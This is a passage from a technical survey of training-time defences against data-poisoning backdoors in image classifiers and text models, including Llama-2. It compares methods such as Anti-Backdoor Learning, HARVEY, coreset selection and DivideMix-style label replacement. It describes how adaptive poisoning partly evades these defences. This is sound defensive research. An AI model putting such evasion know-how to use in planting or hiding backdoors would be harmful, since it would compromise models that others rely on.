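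Liu also tried training the network's features without labels, on the poisoned images and an extra collection of clean ones, and then using PRL to train only the last layer. When a fifth of CIFAR-10 was labelled and CIFAR-100 was the extra collection, accuracy on images with the patch was 83.7% at 15% poison, compared with 64.4% for PRL with the minimax step. At 25% poison, accuracy fell to 26.9%, but also limiting how strongly the last layer could amplify any feature raised it to 80.8%.

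### Setting the discard rate without knowing the poisoning rate

The two direct tests used poison rates of 0.2% and of 15% or more, but most attacks in the literature fall between those rates. A trigger in that range can be strong or weak, so neither set of results reliably predicts which kind of failure to expect.

Liu did test what happens when the defender does not know the poisoning rate. He set the discard rate to 50% in every case, arguing that no method could learn from data that was more than half poisoned. With a true rate of 15%, PRL with the minimax step still correctly classified 68.0% of images with the patch. Clean accuracy was 68.1%, about 12 points lower than with the correct rate. Overestimating the rate therefore greatly reduces that method's clean accuracy but is fairly safe. It would be riskier for plain small-loss selection because, when the backdoor is strong, discarding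 more data leaves a higher share of poisoned examples in what remains.

The planted-trigger check suggested for loss plots can also show which situation is more likely. The defender relabels the planted images as one class and records how often the selection keeps them in each epoch. If it drops nearly all of them by the end of the warm-up, small-loss selection has some chance against a similar trigger. If it keeps them more often than ordinary images, a higher discard rate will not help, and the defender needs a method that treats unusually low loss as the warning sign. For a noise-robust loss, the defender can do the same run but record the average of $p^q$ over the planted images instead of the share kept. Repeating the trial with a fainter trigger and with fewer images is worthwhile before choosing a method.

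## Removing the examples learned fastest

Small-loss selection keeps the poison when a backdoor is strong, so several defences instead treat the examples the network fits first as probable poison. They either exclude these examples from training or train the network to unlearn them.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

The first well-known defence of this kind is Anti-Backdoor Learning, which comes from the same 2021 paper as the loss curves. The method keeps the losses of clean images up while it looks for the poison. In Li and colleagues' standard setup, training takes 100 epochs and has three steps:

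1. For the first 20 epochs, minimise the average of $\text{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss of example $i$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This is local gradient ascent.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10.
3. For the other 80 epochs, minimise the average loss on the remaining 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%. The network keeps learning most of the data and unlearns the labels of the isolated images.

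A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the label a probability of about 0.61, so it never becomes very confident about a typical clean image. The sign also flips for poisoned images, but Li and colleagues argue that the loss on these images falls too fast for the reversal to hold it at the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the isolated 1% did contain a larger share of poisoned images with local gradient ascent than without it. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 further widened the gap between the losses on clean and poisoned images, but training became less stable at 1.5.

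Isolating 500 images is enough even when the attacker has poisoned 5,000. The other 4,500 stay in the main part of the dataset, and the network keeps learning the trigger from them. But step 3 subtracts one average from another, so each isolated image has 99 times the weight of any other image. If all 500 are poisoned, their total weight is 1, while the remaining 4,500 have a total weight of $4{,}500/49{,}500 \approx 0.09$. Every poisoned image also has the same trigger and the same label, so unlearning the link between them on a few images weakens it for all. Random labelling errors have no such link in common, so unlearning 500 of them would do nothing about the rest.

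At 10% poison on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 89.1% for the same network trained on unpoisoned data. The attacks that succeeded most often were Blend (16.2%), IAB (18.5%), which generates a different trigger for each image, and a composite attack (29.8%). Even with half the dataset poisoned, BadNets succeeded only 5.0% of the time. These results were impressive in 2021, when the three defences in the comparison all used clean data to repair a model after training.

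Later tests were much less favourable. For their work on cumulative entropy, Zhao and Wressnegger ran the method five times against each of eight attacks, with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. BadNets succeeded 0.4% of the time, but the average success rate was 35.0% for Blend and 60.0% for WaNet, with standard deviations of 38 and 49 points. WaNet's wide spread suggests that the defence failed almost completely in about three of the five runs and worked in the rest.

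The method also lowers clean accuracy when the training data isn't poisoned, from 94.6% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 37.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. This happens because step 3 always unlearns some examples, and without poison those are easy clean images.

### HARVEY

An earlier paper, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), describes a defence called HARVEY that uses a deliberately backdoored network to find the poisoned examples. Zhao and Wressnegger reason that a trigger is easier to learn than the ordinary task, so a network that has learned little except the trigger should detect poison better than one meant to learn only clean data.

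1. Train a network for 20 epochs and take the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as the first suspect set.
2. Train a new reference network on the suspect set for ten epochs, then spend one epoch raising its loss on the images that look clean.
3. Split the whole dataset again with the reference network. Take the lower-loss half of the suspicious part as the next suspect set, and return to step 2. The split settles after about ten rounds.
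4. Use the reference network from the first round to rescue clean images from the final suspicious part.
5. Train the real classifier on everything that now looks clean.

Step 4 is necessary because the last reference network is strongly biased towards the target class. If that class is "bird", both genuine birds and poisoned trucks have a low loss. The first reference network has still learned some of the ordinary task, so it can distinguish between them.

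HARVEY ranks images by reverse cross-entropy, $C(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the label and $C$ is a constant. Symmetric cross-entropy adds this bounded term to handle noisy labels by limiting an example's influence, but HARVEY uses it to measure suspicion. The term runs from 0 to $C$, so the midpoint is a natural place to split the dataset, and an image is suspicious if the reference network gives its label a probability above one half. When Zhao and Wressnegger ranked images by ordinary cross-entropy instead, clean accuracy under the Blend attack fell from 93.4% to 87.8%, because the split discarded too many clean images.

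With 10% of the training data poisoned, HARVEY kept all six tested attacks below 2% success on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it removed 99.7% of the poisoned images on average, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.6%. But just 66% of the images it removed were poisoned. In the BadNets test the share was 55.7%, so HARVEY discarded roughly 4,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones. The small drop in accuracy suggests that CIFAR-10 has more easy images than the network needs.

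### Coresets that leave out the poison

Another group of defences comes from research on coresets. A coreset is a small subset of a dataset, chosen so that training on it gives nearly the same model as training on the whole dataset. The usual purpose is to save computation, but some ways of choosing a coreset also happen to leave out poisoned examples.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *COLLIDER*, start from a coreset method made for noisy labels. At each epoch it looks for at most $k$ examples whose gradients best represent those of the whole dataset:

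$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ \sum_{i}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \lVert\nabla\ell_i-\nabla\ell_j\rVert.$$

The method assumes that clean examples have similar gradients, while bad examples have scattered ones. This is closer to small-loss selection than to its reverse. After three epochs, the poisoned images in the dataset tended to have larger gradients than the clean ones, which usually means the network fits them poorly. The poison made up 10% of the target class, or about 1% of the dataset, so the backdoor was probably weak at that stage.

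The difference in gradients faded after the first few epochs, and the coreset method alone left BadNets with a 74.9% success rate. COLLIDER therefore adds a second criterion, local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If doubling the distance takes in four times as many neighbours, the dimension is 2, and if it takes in eight times as many, the dimension is 3. With $r_i$ as the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour in the network's features, the estimate is

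$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1},$$

where $k$ is now the number of neighbours. Poisoned images generally had higher values, so once the features have become meaningful, COLLIDER favours images with low ones. This cut BadNets to 4.8% and the label-consistent attack to 5.2%. However, clean accuracy in the BadNets test fell from 92.2% to 80.7%, partly because the coreset contained only 30% of the images.

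Other coreset methods prefer examples that the network finds difficult, on the grounds that it has little more to learn from the rest. EL2N, an older score of this type, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, averaged over epochs:

$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t(x)-e_{\tilde{y}}\rVert_2.$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the list of class probabilities after epoch $t$, and $e_{\tilde{y}}$ has a 1 for the label and a 0 for every other class. EL2N was not meant as a defence, but Zhao and Wressnegger trained on the highest-scoring images from a dataset with 5% Blend poison. The attack then succeeded only 2% to 6% of the time.

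Scores from a single epoch were much less reliable. Zhao and Wressnegger tried three: the entropy of the prediction, the margin between the two most probable classes, and the network's lack of confidence in its top class. Each occasionally gave a nearly clean coreset, but more often the coreset contained many poisoned images, and their share changed sharply from one epoch to the next. The problem grew worse late in training. Summing the scores over many epochs brought the share of poisoned images close to zero for entropy and margin, but not for lack of confidence.

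EL2N also averages over epochs, but it failed against WaNet, probably because it uses the label. The table compares EL2N with entropy at one point in training, using invented predictions over ten classes. Both methods keep the images with the highest scores.

| Image | Prediction | EL2N | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean truck | 98% truck | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Poisoned truck labelled "bird", trigger learned | 98% bird | 0.02 | 0.14 |
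| Poisoned truck labelled "bird", trigger not yet learned | 98% truck | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| Poisoned truck labelled "bird", trigger half learned | 49% truck, 49% bird | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Hard clean cat | 40% cat, 30% dog | 0.68 | 1.71 |

Until the network learns the trigger, a poisoned image of a truck has almost the highest possible EL2N score, so the coreset will include the poisoned images if the backdoor is learned slowly. The image's entropy is low, however, because the network assigns nearly all the probability to "truck". Entropy rises only while the prediction is shifting from "truck" to the attacker's label. Cumulative entropy can therefore exclude many poisoned images whether the network learns the trigger early or late, as long as the shift is fairly quick.

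### Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection

Zhao and Wressnegger built their 2026 defence, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection, on this score. Rescaling the entropies to run from 0 to 1 in each epoch stops any one stage of training from dominating the total. If $\bar{H}_t(x)$ is the rescaled entropy of example $x$ after epoch $t$, its cumulative entropy is

$$\text{CENT}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar{H}_t(x).$$

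The defence has three phases:

1. Warm up the network on the whole dataset for ten epochs. Find the average entropy of the images whose labels it predicts correctly, and count how many images score above that average. This count becomes the size of the coreset.
2. For each of the next 40 epochs, train on the whole dataset, partly unlearn the images with above-average entropy, and add the new entropies to the running score.
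3. Select the images with the highest scores, discard the network, and train a new one on the selected images alone.

The defence unlearns images it is meant to keep, to stop the entropy gap between clean and poisoned images from closing as training goes on. The unlearning step trains on softened labels, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning maximises the loss. With ten classes and the usual setting, the target probability is 0.19 for the image's label and 0.09 for each of the others. These targets keep the network uncertain about hard images without making training diverge, and a penalty on changes to the weights limits the side effects. This step applies only to the temporary network.

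The selection ranks the whole dataset together, because equal quotas for each class would mean filling the target class's quota from a group that may be one third poison. The coreset therefore contains fewer images from easy classes, but accuracy on each class stayed close to that of a network trained on the full clean dataset.

These are the average attack success rates in Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 5%, which for the label-consistent attack means half of the target class. Without a defense, success rates were at least 95%.

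| Attack | Anti-Backdoor Learning | HARVEY | Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Blend | 35.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Label-consistent | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| IAB (trigger varies by image) | 3.1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| WaNet | 60.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| ISSBA (trigger varies by image) | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Low Frequency (smooth trigger) | 41.4% | 39.6% | 3.0% |
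| Adaptive Blend | 62.4% | 75.4% | 5.7% |
| Average clean accuracy | 88.6% | 93.7% | 94.4% |

HARVEY nearly matches Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection, a newer defence, on six attacks and fails on the other two. Adaptive Blend is designed to be hard to separate from clean data. It puts only random pieces of the trigger on each training image, then uses a stronger trigger at test time. Some of this poison got past even the newer defence and made up 0.54% of its coreset, or roughly 150 images.

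Clean accuracy equalled that of undefended training, although the coresets contained only 54% to 58% of the images. The method sets this share automatically, and it varies by dataset. Under the Blend attack, it kept 33% of a traffic-sign dataset and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet. Without poison, the method reached 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 94.6% and 62.2% for ordinary training. Training the final network on fewer images saves time, so the whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and only 25% longer on Tiny-ImageNet.

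An attacker who knows the defence can do somewhat better. Poisoning only the images with the highest cumulative entropy raised the success rate of Adaptive Blend to 11.7% and of WaNet to 6.4%. Giving random labels to half of the poisoned images was more effective, with IAB succeeding 71.3% of the time without the defence and 30.0% with it. An attacker might well prefer that to a near-perfect trigger whose success rate falls to 1.2% under the defence.

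At a poisoning rate of 1%, the lowest tested, attack success stayed under 5%, though the selection became slightly more likely to include poison. The experiments leave out ordinary labelling errors. This could be a serious gap, because a network may be uncertain for many epochs while it memorises a wrong label. If 9% of 50,000 labels were wrong by accident and all of them entered a coreset of 27,000 images, they would make up about 17% of it.

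### Letting a shallow model absorb the trigger

*From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from the one that ran the PRL experiments, applies the same principle to text without removing any examples. Its method, Denoised Product of Experts, trains two models together. One is a shallow model made from the first few layers of a language model, which should learn little beyond simple patterns such as a trigger word. The other is the full model that the practitioner intends to use.

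During training, the two models make a joint prediction. If $p$ is the full model's list of class probabilities and $b$ is the shallow model's, the joint prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \beta\log b),$$

where $\beta$ sets the shallow model's influence. Both models learn from the loss on $\hat{p}$, and only the full model is used afterwards.

Suppose that a negative film review contains the trigger and is labeled "positive". The full model assigns "positive" a probability of 50%, while the shallow model has learned the trigger and assigns it 99%. With $\beta=1$, the joint prediction is also 99% "positive". The size of the gradient on the full model's score is proportional to one minus the joint probability, which is 0.01 here and would be 0.5 if the full model were training alone, so the full model learns almost nothing from this review. On a review without a trigger, a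 shallow model that finds no easy pattern assigns 50% to each class, and the full model learns as usual.

The false label can still do some harm. If the full model classifies the review correctly and gives "positive" only 5%, the joint prediction for "positive" is 84%, and the push towards the wrong label is 0.16. If the full model were trained alone, the push would be 0.95. The method adds a noisy-label step to reduce the remaining harm. Liu and colleagues compared four options for this step: R-Drop, which trains the model to give consistent predictions when random parts of it are switched off; label smoothing; giving less weight to examples on which the shallow model is confident; and symmetric cross-entropy.

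The table shows attack success on SST-2, a two-class dataset of film reviews. The poisoning rate was 5% when the trigger was a word or a sentence, and 20% when it was a particular sentence structure or a mixture of all three.

| Training method | Word | Sentence | Structure | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Two models, no noisy-label step | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
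| With R-Drop | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| With label smoothing | 10.0% | 23.9% | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| With reweighting | 7.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| With symmetric cross-entropy | 10.1% | 25.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% |
| Trained on clean data | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 20.6% |

The last row is the baseline. Adding a trigger to a short review can change its apparent meaning, and a model with only two classes will often give the target label by mistake. Most of the protection comes from the shallow model. R-Drop and reweighting helped against all four kinds of trigger, but symmetric cross-entropy, the most familiar of the four noisy-label losses, had little effect or worsened the results.

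No step was best in every case. On AG News, a dataset of news stories in four classes, label smoothing worked best, while symmetric cross-entropy raised the success rate of the mixed trigger from 9.7% to 19.3%. The steps helped clean accuracy more on this dataset. Without any of these steps, accuracy was about three to five points below that of a model trained on clean data, and label smoothing closed most of that gap for three of the four attacks. The approach also worked with Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, where R-Drop reduced success rates on SST-2 to between 7.3% and 19.5%.

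The two models also help tune the defense when there are no clean data. Liu and colleagues collect the training examples whose labels the shallow model predicts with near certainty but the full model gives a low probability, and treat them as probable poison. Good settings should make the full model reject those labels while still fitting the examples for which the two models' predictions are reversed. But this depends on the shallow model learning the trigger, and every attack in these tests had a poisoning rate of at least 5%. The shallow model might not learn a rarer trigger.

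### When the poison is not learned early

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* shows that the reversed rule can fail badly. It compares loss distributions early in training for two versions of an attack. In the first, every image with the trigger has the target label, and the poisoned images have lower losses than the clean ones. The second adds cover images, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, and the network then fits the clean images first.

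Cover images make a trigger harder to learn by weakening its link to the target label. If there are as many cover images as poisoned ones, the trigger predicts the target label only half the time. A network that relied on the trigger alone could not get its average loss on the poisoned images below 0.69 without doing even worse on the cover images. The network needs another feature to tell the two groups apart, and finding one takes longer.

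The paper tests three attacks at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%: a patch in the corner, Adaptive Blend with cover images, and Freq, a clean-label attack with a fine, high-frequency pattern. At 0.3%, only 150 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned, but the patch still succeeded 99% of the time, Freq 70% and Adaptive Blend 51%. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method detected. The method in the first row, a variant of the isolation step in Anti-Backdoor Learning, flags the 5% of images with the lowest loss after ten epochs.

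| Method | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Adaptive Blend, 5% | Adaptive Blend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 1% |
| Label check | 1% | 5% | 98% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance check | 98% | 99% | 99% | 7% | 91% | 97% |
| Both checks | 99% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 93% | 93% |

Picking 5% of the images at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned ones, so the lowest-loss rule did worse than chance in four of the six cases. When that happens, the defense unlearns clean images and leaves the backdoor in place.

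The paper's own method, Prototype-Guided Robust Learning, combines a check for each kind of backdoor. It needs ten trusted images per class, which it uses to warm up the network and to compute a prototype for each class, the average of that class's features. In the label check, the method compares each training image with the prototypes and trains on the image only if the best match agrees with its label. A rule that spreads the matches roughly evenly over the classes stops the network from assigning everything to one class early in training. Without that rule, clean accuracy fell to 16% and attack success was 99%.

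The distance check measures how far an image's features lie from those of the trusted images in its labelled class. About 90% of images get a weight of 1. The other weights fall with distance and can reach −1. The network unlearns each image with a negative weight until it no longer predicts that image's label.

The paper assigns the label check to weak backdoors and the distance check to strong ones, but its results don't fully fit this division. The distance check alone caught 99% of Adaptive Blend at a 5% poisoning rate, and failed only at 0.3%. For the patch at 0.3%, both the lowest-loss rule and the label check missed nearly all the poisoned images. The network probably learned this trigger too late for those images to have the very lowest losses, but early enough for their features to match their false labels. A backdoor learned at a moderate speed can therefore evade both a rule for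 fast-learned poison and a rule for slow-learned poison.

With both checks, attack success was below 2% in every case and clean accuracy was above 90%. Training took 4.4 hours instead of 3.8. With only one trusted image per class, the method still stopped the patch at 5%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 87% because it rejected more clean images. The comparison covers eight earlier defences and leaves out Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection, so it is unclear how cumulative entropy would do at 0.3%.

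### Whether to keep or discard low-loss examples

A defender who has plotted the losses or tested a planted trigger may already know whether to remove the examples learned fastest. If a group of otherwise unrelated images in one class reaches almost zero loss within two epochs, discarding that group makes sense. Without such a sign, the defender has to weigh two possible mistakes, which have different consequences.

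Discarding easy clean images usually does less harm than discarding hard ones, as small-loss selection does, because hard images are more difficult to replace. Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection dropped more than 40% of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, because many easy images resemble one another. The advantage is smaller when the data contain little repetition. When Zhao and Wressnegger cut CIFAR-10 to its most informative half before poisoning it, their defence still kept attack success under 5%, but clean accuracy dropped by one to two points.

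The main drawback of this defence is that favouring difficult examples also favours mislabelled ones. A practitioner with noisy data could first audit the labels using features from a model that was not trained on them, then apply cumulative entropy to the remaining examples. The audit should remove many accidental labelling errors and much of the dirty-label poison that the network would learn late, and the entropy score should remove poison that it learns early. This order follows from how the two methods work, but the experiments above do not test it. As with two label audits, the cautious choice is to keep only examples that pass both tests.

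A clean-label attack at a low poisoning rate could still go undetected, because a label audit cannot catch it and the network may not learn the trigger early enough for the entropy of the poisoned images to stand out. The distance check, which needs trusted images, was the method that worked against Freq at 0.3%. Checking ten images per class by hand takes little time for a dataset with ten classes and is probably worth doing before relying on any rule about which examples the network learns first.

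## Discarding or replacing suspect labels

Deleting a suspect example discards its image as well as its label, although a poisoned picture of a truck still shows a truck. Semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, lets the defender keep the image and remove only the label. The network then trains on the image with a pseudo-label, which a model assigns to replace the label supplied.

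Replacing suspect labels with pseudo-labels works only if the defender removes the right labels and the pseudo-labels are correct for images that still contain the trigger. Methods built for ordinary label noise can fail at both steps.

### How DivideMix works

The standard example for ordinary label noise comes from Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*. The method trains two networks as follows:

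1. Warm up both networks on the whole dataset with cross-entropy, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10.
2. At the start of each later epoch, compute each network's loss on every example and fit a mixture of two bell curves to those losses. The curve with the lower mean should cover the correctly labelled examples. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the sizes of the two groups and $N$ is the normal density, the probability that example $i$ belongs to the low-loss group is

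$$w_i = \frac{a_1 N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{a_1 N(\ell_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+a_2 N(\ell_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)}.$$

3. Exchange the results, so that network A's losses decide which labels network B trusts, and the reverse. Examples with $w_i$ of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others lose them.
4. Refine each trusted label by mixing it with the network's own prediction $p_i$, giving $w_i\tilde{y}_i + (1-w_i)p_i$.
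5. Give each unlabelled image a pseudo-label, the average of both networks' predictions on randomly altered copies of it.
6. Sharpen the refined labels and the pseudo-labels by squaring each probability and rescaling them to add up to 1.
7. Train on both groups with MixMatch.

MixMatch is an older semi-supervised method that blends examples in pairs. It draws a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, sets $\lambda' = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$, and combines two images and their labels:

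$$x' = \lambda' x_1 + (1-\lambda')x_2, \qquad q' = \lambda' q_1 + (1-\lambda')q_2.$$

The partner can come from either group, so a labelled image may contain a faint copy of an unlabelled one. The total loss is the cross-entropy on blends made mostly from a labelled image, plus the squared error on the rest multiplied by a weight $\lambda_u$. DivideMix also adds a term that stops the network from assigning every image to one class.

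For example, suppose the losses are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The low-loss curve covers 80% of the images, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The other curve has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Image | Loss | $w$ | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean truck | 0.05 | 0.999 | Kept |
| Hard clean dog | 0.20 | 0.57 | Kept and refined |
| Poisoned truck labelled "bird", trigger not learned | 0.60 | Near 0 | Removed |
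| Poisoned truck labelled "bird", trigger learned | 0.00 | 0.999 | Kept |

If the network gives the dog image a probability of 80% for "cat" and 20% for "dog", refinement produces 66% "dog" and 34% "cat". Sharpening changes these to 78% and 22%. This hard clean example keeps most of its label, whereas small-loss selection might have discarded it.

The method works well on random errors. With 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured an average clean accuracy of 92.9% over the last ten epochs, compared with 26.1% for cross-entropy. With 40% asymmetric noise, the method reached 92.1% and cross-entropy 72.3%. Training took 5.2 hours, compared with 4.3 hours for a later version of co-teaching.

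### How a strong backdoor defeats the split

The last row of the table shows the step that fails. If the network learns the trigger during the ten warm-up epochs, the poisoned images have almost no loss and their labels enter the trusted half. Refinement then leaves these labels unchanged, because $w$ is close to 1 and the network already predicts them. As with co-teaching, a second network does not help if both networks have learned the same trigger.

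Poisoned images in the untrusted half are also a threat. Both networks predict "bird" when the trigger is present, so the pseudo-label restores the false label that the split had removed.

A milder form of this problem occurs with ordinary noise. Asymmetric label errors are consistent, and the DivideMix networks fitted them so quickly during warm-up that most losses were near zero and the mixture model could no longer separate clean from mislabeled examples. Penalizing confident predictions during warm-up spread the losses out again. The penalty probably would not fix the split under a strong backdoor, because it makes every prediction less confident and images with an easy trigger should still be among the best fitted.

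One of Huang and colleagues' ablations resembles DivideMix, which they did not test. They learned a network's features through ordinary supervised training on the poisoned labels, kept only the labels of the lowest-loss half of the dataset, and then trained on the whole dataset with MixMatch. BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time, Blend 99.9%, Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack 98.5% and WaNet 98.4%.

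### Splitting on features learned without labels

Huang and colleagues' method, Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense, computes the losses on features learned without labels. These features place a truck image containing the trigger near other trucks, which makes its false label, "bird", hard to fit, so small-loss selection can find the poisoned image.

After learning the features, the defender freezes them and trains only the final layers on all the labels for ten epochs, using symmetric cross-entropy. The defender then keeps the labels for only the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. In the last stage, the defender trains the whole network with MixMatch for 190 epochs on CIFAR-10 and repeats the split after every epoch.

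The filter keeps nearly all poisoned images out of the trusted half. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a random half would contain about 1,250 poisoned images, but the trusted half contained 8 for BadNets, 6 for Blend and 38 for WaNet. For the label-consistent attack, which poisoned 2.5% of the dataset, it contained 13.

Surprisingly, a loss filter catches some of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack. Huang and colleagues explain that the attack's perturbations make a picture of a bird resemble other classes to a network. The effect was fairly weak. Of the target-class images that the filter ranked as most suspicious, 43% were poisoned, compared with 25% expected from a random choice.

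This table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10. The last four columns give attack success rates.

| Version | Clean accuracy, BadNets | BadNets | Blend | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.9% | 100% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Features from ordinary training, then filter and MixMatch | 93.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Label-free features, final layers trained with cross-entropy | 82.3% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
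| The same with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.3% | 5.1% | 6.2% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| The same, then final layers tuned on the trusted half | 78.9% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Full method | 92.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Most of the protection comes from the frozen features, which cut attack success to around 10% or less even when no labels are removed. Some of the remaining attack success is ordinary error, because a classifier with 82% accuracy would assign about 2% of images to any given wrong class. MixMatch mainly recovers the accuracy lost by freezing the features. The choice of noise-robust loss matters little, since generalized cross-entropy gave almost the same results as symmetric cross-entropy in the full method.

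The share of labels to keep is the main setting. A trusted portion of 30% still gave fairly high accuracy, but a very large one can include enough poisoned data to recreate the backdoor during fine-tuning. A defender should therefore err on the side of removing too many labels, which does much less harm here than deleting the images.

In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) later tested this defense on CIFAR-10 against IAB, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, and measured a 100% attack success rate. They attribute this to the ten epochs in which the final layers train on every label, including the poisoned ones.

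Some results also conflict. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, Gao and colleagues found that the Blend attack succeeded 100% of the time against this defence, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported 0.2%. The random choice of classes or small differences in training could explain the difference. A defender should not assume that a published figure will carry over to a new dataset.

### Growing a clean pool from a few seed images

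Gao and colleagues' method, Adaptively Splitting Dataset, starts with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean and treats everything else as unlabelled, so it avoids an early stage of training on all the labels. It then divides the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool, and removes the labels from the polluted pool. The defender trains the network on both pools with MixMatch and splits the data again every epoch.

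On CIFAR-10, the clean pool grows in three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Images in the clean pool | Size of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 60 | The seeds, plus the images with the lowest loss in each class | Rises from 100 to about 1,200 |
| 2 | Next 30 | The half of the dataset with the lowest loss | 25,000 |
| 3 | Last 30 | The half whose loss falls least in a trial epoch | 25,000 |

In stage 1, the pool gains ten images per class every five epochs. Adding equal numbers per class keeps easy classes from dominating the pool while it is small, which would make accuracy collapse. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the pool faster, many poisoned images entered it and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack.

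Stage 2 ranks the whole dataset at once rather than each class separately, for the same reason as Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection. In a test with 20% poison, keeping an equal number of samples from each class failed to stop the BadNets attack.

By the end of stage 2, the network fits most clean images well and does not respond to the trigger. The poisoned images have a high loss, as intended, but so do the hard clean ones. To tell them apart, stage 3 uses the meta-split:

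1. Copy the network.
2. Train the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset, with all the original labels.
3. Measure how much the loss on each image falls between the network and the copy.
4. Put the half with the smallest falls in the clean pool, and discard the copy.

The copy learns a strong trigger within the epoch, so the loss on poisoned images drops sharply. Hard clean images have no such shortcut. Here is what this looks like with invented losses:

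| Image | Loss before | Loss in the copy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Hard clean | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.30 |
| Poisoned | 4.60 | 0.05 | 4.55 |

Networks learn strong backdoors quickly, which defeats ordinary small-loss selection. The meta-split uses this speed as a warning sign of poisoning. This is safe because the model copy never becomes the final classifier.

With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (2.5% for the label-consistent attack), the method kept the success rates of all six tested attacks, including IAB, at or below 1.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 93.3%, compared with 94.2% without a defence and 91.5% for Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense. With 1% poisoned, success rates were 1.8% for BadNets, 3.9% for Blend and 3.6% for WaNet. Leaving out the meta-split reduced clean accuracy to about 80% in a test with heavier poisoning.

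Adaptively Splitting Dataset is also faster, taking 2.8 hours on CIFAR-10 against 12.7 for the older method. Part of the difference is that Gao and colleagues trained the older method's label-free features for 1,000 epochs, while Huang and colleagues had used 100. With 100 epochs, the older method would take roughly five hours.

The trial epoch needs careful tuning. If the copy trains for several epochs, it starts to fit hard clean images, and they drop out of the clean pool. If every layer of the copy trains and only 1% of the data is poisoned, the losses on poisoned and clean images fall by more similar amounts, as one would expect from a backdoor that takes longer to learn, and more poisoned images enter the clean pool. Gao and colleagues therefore update only part of the copy, but their main text and appendix give different layers and optimisers, so anyone reproducing the method should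 check the code.

The seed images matter a great deal:

| Seed images in total | Attack success, BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The method tolerated up to three poisoned images among the 100 seeds. With four, the Blend attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and the label-consistent attack 98.9%. A defender should therefore choose seeds from a source the attacker could not reach, because a person checking by eye will miss a faint trigger on a correctly labelled image.

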